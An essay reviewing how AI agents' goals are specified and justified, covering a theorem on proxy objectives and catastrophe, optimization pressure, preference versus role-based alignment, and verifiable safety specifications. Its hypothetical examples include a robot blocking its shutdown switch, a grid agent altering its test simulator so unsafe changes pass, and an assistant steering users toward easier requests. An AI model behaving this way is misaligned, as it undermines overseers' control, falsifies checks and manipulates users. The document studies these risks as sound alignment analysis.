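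A robot that aims for a range often has less reason to resist shutdown. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time if nobody switches it off. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 45%, which is enough if the user asked for at least 40%. Blocking the switch raises its chance to 81%. If the user asked for at least 80%, the robot has to block the switch to meet the request, even though it isn't maximizing anything.

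### How much must designers specify?

Byrnes shows how particular costs could go wrong. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy ask how much information any objective would need to be safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, they study objectives that score only outcomes, where an outcome can be the whole history of what an agent observes. They contrast these consequentialist objectives with ones that score actions directly, such as copying what a person would do.

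Their designer has true preferences $r^*$ over outcomes but can only give the agent a proxy, $\hat{r}$. The agent knows its environment and chooses whichever policy has the highest expected proxy reward. Two reference points define a catastrophe:

- **Contemporary value, $V_0$:** the best expected true reward of any policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and stays there, which is useless but mostly harmless.
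- **Primordial value, $\bar{V}$:** the best expected true reward if a very capable agent maximizes a reward function chosen with no such information. It might rearrange the world into a pattern that nobody wanted.

Marklund and colleagues expect the second to be much worse than the first. They place a safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. An agent is therefore catastrophic only if it does worse than the useless robot on the floor.

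One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading is too high. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. This increases both the reward and the risk of a massive blackout. An agent that took random actions would probably never get a change to the software accepted.

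Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's preferences:

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2)\Big)$$

The left side is at most the number of bits in the message the designer uses to specify the proxy. On the right, $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case, and $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The divergence between the two coins is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability, $p_{\text{att}}$, is the largest of these chances.

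Attainability matters because the designer may not know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose every outcome is randomly assigned one of 1,000 labels, and only outcomes with one particular label will turn out to be possible. The designer doesn't know which label. The agent will choose the possible outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so for most of the 1,000 labels, the highest-ranked outcome with that label must be safe. The designer therefore needs to specify a long list of safe outcomes, not just one.

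With a safety threshold of 0.5 and $\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2$ equal to 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. An attainability of one in 1,000 makes the minimum 4,000 bits, and one in a billion makes it 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

Half a gigabyte is small compared with the training text of a language model, which LeCun's slides estimate at about 20 terabytes, and some of that text is evidence about what people want. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. That would be impossible to supply, but these figures are rough guesses. The theorem proves how the requirement grows, while the claim that real designers can't meet it depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

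### What the theorem assumes

The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, since someone who knows that a broken glass is bad on Monday can infer that it is bad on Tuesday. A second theorem therefore sorts outcomes into groups whose members are equally good, though learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. Attainability in the formula then means the chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

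Marklund and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help much if the outcomes in a group were all possible or all impossible together. That seems unlikely for broad groups. If there are 1,000 acceptable places for the cup, and each is independently available 1% of the time, at least one is available more than 99.99% of the time. If a designer can describe a broad group of safe outcomes that is nearly always available, the bound no longer includes the long list of alternatives. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can describe such groups without including disasters. "The cup is somewhere on the shelf" is broad and easy to reach, but it includes outcomes where the glass is broken.

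The designer must also settle on the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it instead, with the agent asking about uncertain outcomes and the designer responding to what the agent does. They don't establish when this would prevent a catastrophe. An update would come too late if the agent caused one before anybody noticed a problem.

### When a weaker agent does better

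Their third theorem concerns agents that maximize the proxy only partly. The agent begins with a range of uninformed policies, $P_0$, and pays a penalty for moving away from them, like the one developers use when training language models. The best distribution over policies is then:

$$\hat{P}_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda\, \hat{r}(\pi)}$$

Here $\hat{r}(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$, and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. At zero pressure the agent ignores the proxy, and at very high pressure it nearly always chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

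Suppose there are 1,000 policies and the agent starts out equally likely to choose any of them. Of these, 899 do nothing useful and have a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. Another 100 are helpful and have 1 for both. The last one exploits a flaw in the proxy, so its proxy reward is 2 but its true reward is −10. The average true reward changes with the pressure:

| Optimization pressure $\lambda$ | Average true reward |
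|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −5.4 |
| No limit | −10 |

A little pressure makes the helpful policies more likely while the harmful one remains rare, but with more pressure the harmful one comes to dominate. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy at some level of pressure does better than the contemporary value. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires that some of the starting policies be better than others in the real environment.

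The theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount of pressure. In this example, a designer who watched only the proxy reward would see it rise all the way down the table. Developers already limit pressure with such penalties and by stopping training early. Both methods also limit how useful an agent can become, so a company competing to build the most capable agent has a reason to relax them.

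### Which designs fall under the theorem?

An agent falls under the theorem if its objective ranks outcomes, it maximizes that objective, and its designer chose the objective without knowing the environment. The absence of a reward function doesn't affect any of these conditions:

| Goal | Does it rank outcomes? | Does the agent maximize? | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's task cost with fixed guardrails | Yes | Yes | Yes, if designers fix all the costs in advance |
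| A photograph | Yes, by latent distance | Yes | Only if the user chooses it without knowing the situation |
| A condition to make true | Yes, as success or failure | Yes, it looks for success | Only if the user chooses it without knowing the situation |
| A prior preference over observations | It ranks distributions of outcomes | It minimizes expected free energy | Not in general, but nearly if the preference is sharply peaked |
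| A range for an expected total | Only as acceptable or unacceptable on average | No | No |
| A written instruction to a language model | Unclear | Not explicitly | Unknown |
| A rule about actions | No | Not over outcomes | No |

Goals given as photographs or conditions have an advantage here, though it doesn't come from avoiding a reward function. A user who can see that the shelf has space can ask for the cup to go there, without listing alternatives in case the shelf doesn't exist. But the photograph still doesn't specify what should happen to a glass outside the frame, so a very capable planner could cause harm that the user forgot to rule out.

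LeCun wants guardrails to be unchangeable so that the agent can't drift toward bad behaviour or have its basic drives altered. But then people can't correct a guardrail after discovering a mistake in it. It would be better if the designers could change the guardrails but the agent couldn't, though a capable agent might then have a reason to influence the designers.

Range-seeking agents avoid the theorem because they don't maximize, but language models are harder to classify. Developers train them partly on outcomes, then usually deploy them with their networks frozen. Marklund and colleagues note that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimizing for outcomes, but might behave as if it were. They leave the question of its safety to future research.

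The theorem doesn't apply to rules about actions, but turning such a rule into a cost can make it apply to the agent again. Suppose the cup robot must never move its arm fast near a person. LeCun's planner could represent this as a cost of 1 for each violation and add up the violations it predicts. If it expected five violations that afternoon because its owner kept leaning over the table, it might shove the owner out of the kitchen, since the shove would count as only one violation. A robot that checked each action against the rule would not shove anyone, whatever it expected to happen later.

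Such rules limit what an agent can achieve as well as the harm it can do. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Nobody can write down the right actions in advance for an unsolved problem. A designer could reward the agent for finding a cure and forbid particular actions, but the agent's search would then favour whatever harmful methods the rules did not cover.

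## What justifies a goal that no reward defines

When an agent maximizes a reward, we can explain its choice of plan precisely by showing that no other plan it considered had a higher expected return. Suppose the cup robot gets 1 for shelving the cup and loses 0.01 for each second it takes. Sweeping the glass off the shelf first takes 10 seconds in all, and moving it to the table first takes 30, so the plans return 0.9 and 0.7. Comparing these returns explains why the robot broke the glass, but it doesn't explain why the reward function has no penalty for breakage. With a penalty of 0.5, sweeping would return only 0.4, and the robot would move the glass instead.

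A designer who defends the first reward function has to appeal to something outside it. A second function that scored reward functions would itself need justification. Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't help either, because it shows that any preferences satisfying its axioms can be expressed as a reward, including a vandal's preference for broken glass. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes this point more generally about expected utility theory, which describes how to satisfy preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable.

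The other designs have first answers of their own, such as the smallest latent distance or the lowest expected free energy, and these need the same kind of support:

| Design | Who supplies the goal, and when? | In what form? | What does the planner compare? | What limits the means? | What supports the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-free exploration | A user, after exploration | A reward function | Expected returns | Only what the reward penalizes | The user's authority |
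| Classical planning | A user, before planning | Facts or a temporal formula | Whether plans reach the goal, and often their length | "Always" goals and standing constraints | The user's request, sometimes checked against the user's expectations |
| Planning toward a picture | A user, before planning | A photograph | Predicted latent distances | Mostly limited foresight | The user's request |
| Active inference | A designer in advance, or the agent's own experience | A probability distribution over observations | Expected free energy | Only what the preferences make unlikely | What the agent expects |
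| Aspiration-based agents | A user, before the task | A range for expected totals | Whether totals can land in the range, then safety criteria | Limits on metrics, and the safety criteria | The user's judgment of what is acceptable |
| Language model agents | Developers in training, then a user | A sentence | Usually no explicit score | Written rules, trained habits and software permissions | The authority of users and developers, within a published standard |
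| LeCun's architecture | Designers in advance, with the task set later | Cost functions | Total predicted costs | Guardrail costs | The designers' judgment |

Most of these justifications amount to the claim that whoever set the goal was entitled to set it.

### The authority of the person who asked

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, a model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with the higher level. This settles many conflicts quickly and makes clear who is responsible for a goal.

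Authority fails to justify a goal when someone who has it asks for something terrible. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that an assistant might cause harm by simply following instructions, for example by helping a user carry out a violent act, and tells its models to make exceptions for specific categories of request. OpenAI gives its safety rules more authority than users' instructions, but that doesn't explain why the rules are good. The natural answer is that they protect the people the violence would hurt, even though those people gave no instructions.

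Authority also covers only some decisions. The robot's owner can decide where to put the cup, but not whether to break a guest's glass. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a user could ask an agent to deploy software, but only the release manager could approve the release.

### What the agent expects

In active inference, the agent pursues what it expects to observe. Sajid and colleagues describe its ultimate goal as keeping a coherent form and persisting over time. This gives some justification for an animal's goals, since the animal would die if it didn't keep its body temperature near the expected value. A robot's persistence matters mainly to the people who want its services, so their reasons would have to justify its goals.

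*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) takes the idea further with Pepper, an active inference agent that receives no reward in training or testing and learns its own preferences. The premise is that an adaptive agent learns the preferences that best reflect its environment. But an agent can also adapt to a bad environment, as some of the agents on the frozen lake did when they came to prefer the hole.

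Knowing what an agent expects helps people predict and correct its behaviour, but doesn't give them a reason to accept its goal. If a designer sets the expectations by hand, the justification for the goal is the designer's judgment, and calling the goal an expectation doesn't add to that justification.

### What people prefer

Alignment researchers usually justify a goal by appealing to people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

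Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist" and identify four claims behind it: that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. They challenge all four but accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

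The central objection is that preferences come from values and reasons, which can change or turn out to be mistaken. Someone might choose tea over coffee every evening because coffee keeps them awake. If the only coffee in the house is decaffeinated, that reason no longer applies, but an agent relying on their past choices would still choose tea for them.

An agent can also change what people want. Suppose it maximizes this total:

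$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state and $c_t$ is the context, such as the user's current instruction. If an assistant gets 0.9 for each easy request and 0.5 for each hard one, it gets 5 for ten hard requests. It could get 9 by persuading the user to make ten easy requests instead, and the user might be happy with every answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want just by checking that it satisfies their expressed preferences.

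One remedy is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this helps when preferences change through learning. It doesn't help when someone's preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, because the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones.

People's immediate approval can also conflict with preferences they would state on reflection. People say they want accurate and honest AI but reward agreement more consistently than correction (Kazeev and Phan, 2026, *Position*), so training on their approval produces flattery.

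Combining the preferences of many people adds another difficulty. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi assumes that the AI system and all the people satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and share the same beliefs. If the system must also prefer whatever everybody prefers, its utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, on the grounds that an impartial person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

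Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted stories. If 100 readers each gain 1 unit of utility and the author loses 20, adding these with equal weights favours copying by 80. A rule that gives copyright holders a veto would let the author block it. Choosing between the sum and the veto requires an argument about fairness, because people's preferences don't determine which rule to use.

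### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards for their roles, which stakeholders would negotiate. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant would meet the standards of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the argument that rational agents must have a utility function, partly because of Thornley's reply to the money pump.

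They argue that developers already train models on such standards, even though developers call this learning preferences. Raters usually judge whether a model's answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it themselves. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, which is the real target of the training.

In this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. It also leaves hard choices open. Someone deciding between two careers may think neither is better. A good assistant would help them understand both, while an agent that assigned each career a number might steer them toward the higher one.

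But roles can have bad standards. Kazeev and Phan discuss places where people treat bribery as an ordinary way to get things done. An AI system that followed local custom there would face pressure to help arrange bribes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that many social norms are oppressive, so they look for standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject. This test comes from contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

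Under contractualism, a valid objection has to concern a principle's effect on particular people. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) contrasts this with objections based on overall welfare. In the copyright example, the author would lose 20 if the system allowed copying, while no reader would lose more than 1 if it didn't. The author therefore has the strongest objection, even though the readers' combined loss would be larger. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) adds that a fair process prevents one party from imposing its view on the others.

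One worry is that people won't agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to, that systems that hardly affect others don't need shared norms, and that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all possible outcomes. The last two replies are fairly convincing. The first is weaker, because somebody has to work out what everyone would accept, and a developer might choose an answer that suits them. Agreement matters most for systems that could seriously harm outsiders, and for these Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

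Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards, which would still be valid under the procedure. They propose a fixed floor under which AI systems should aim to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. But someone still has to choose and interpret the floor, and its parts can conflict. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that some governments require models to endorse particular claims. If a required claim is false, no answer can be both lawful and honest, so the developer has to obey or leave the market.

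Standards designed for people may also fail when machines follow them. Rules on lobbying, for example, developed when a persuasive letter took time to write. An agent could send officials a million such letters without breaking any of those rules.

### A specification that others can check

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to write down the limits on an AI system mathematically and prove that the system respects them. Their design combines a world model with a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. For the cup robot, it could work like this:

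1. The people in the house agree on a specification: the chance of breaking a glass must be at most 1% per task.
2. The planner proposes to reach past the glass.
3. The verifier uses the world model to calculate that this could break the glass up to 3% of the time, and rejects the plan.
4. The planner proposes to move the glass first. The verifier finds a risk of at most 0.4% and lets the robot proceed.

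Nobody has to understand how the planner works, since only the plan needs to pass the check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that classical planners can construct plans that both reach a goal and satisfy a safety specification.

A safety specification can include conditions that reward functions typically can't express, such as some temporal logic rules or comparisons with what would otherwise have happened. It must also be possible to satisfy the specification completely, which reduces the pressure to optimize, much as a target range does for an aspiration-based agent.

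The proof applies to the real world only to the extent that the world model is accurate. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most $\epsilon$, a plan that provably satisfies the specification for $n$ steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

Writing the specification is also difficult. A measurable stand-in for "harm" can fail under strong optimization, as Goodhart's law predicts. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specification from level 0, with no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a specification written in ordinary language.

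Published standards for language models seem closest to level 2. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. The company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomes the constitution's openness but objects that it explains little about how training incorporates it or where Anthropic's more specific guidelines come from. Outsiders can therefore dispute the text, but they can't easily tell how it affects the model.

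Even a clear specification can be unfair. Suppose a landlord specifies that the robot must never damage the landlord's property. The verifier could prove that a plan complies even if the robot would break the tenant's glass. The tenant can read the specification and see the problem, but proving compliance doesn't make the specification fair. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine the acceptable risks, which makes the specification depend on the kind of agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want.

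The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme based on these ideas. The programme originally aimed to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it against such specifications. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann reports that timely international consensus has become less likely. The programme now puts more effort into verification tools and making society more resilient. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over more of the proving. The programme has yet to work out how to make those specifications legitimate to the people they affect and keep them open to challenge.

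### Who can object before the agent acts

Suppose a guest's glass is on the shelf, and the guest wants to object before the robot moves. With a classical planner, the guest can read the goal and the plan, and ask for an "always" constraint. After reward-free exploration, the guest can inspect the reward function and the outcome the model predicts. With an aspiration-based agent, the guest can read the limits and dispute a 1% risk of breakage, although the agent's random choices make its exact actions uncertain. A formal safety specification allows the same kind of objection if the guest, or someone acting for them, can understand the notation.

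With other designs, people can contest only part of the goal in advance. The guest can object to a goal photograph, but not to the list of numbers the encoder derives from it. In LeCun's architecture, people can inspect a written limit on the arm's force, but a network that recognizes broken glass is much harder to check. A small table of prior preferences is readable in advance if a designer sets it by hand. If the agent learns its preferences as it works, they don't exist until it has started.

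With a language model agent, the guest can dispute the instruction and any published standard before the agent acts, but can learn how the model interprets them only from its plans and actions. Software can pause the agent for approval before each action, but that approval usually comes from the user, who may not care about the guest's glass. Without a pause, the guest may be able to object only after the glass is broken.

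A readable goal also doesn't help people who never see it or can't get anyone to change it. Dalrymple and colleagues point to other safety-critical industries, where developers have to state the assumptions behind their safety claims and regulators can challenge them. A household robot's user has no similar duty to explain the robot's goal to a guest or respond to the guest's objections.
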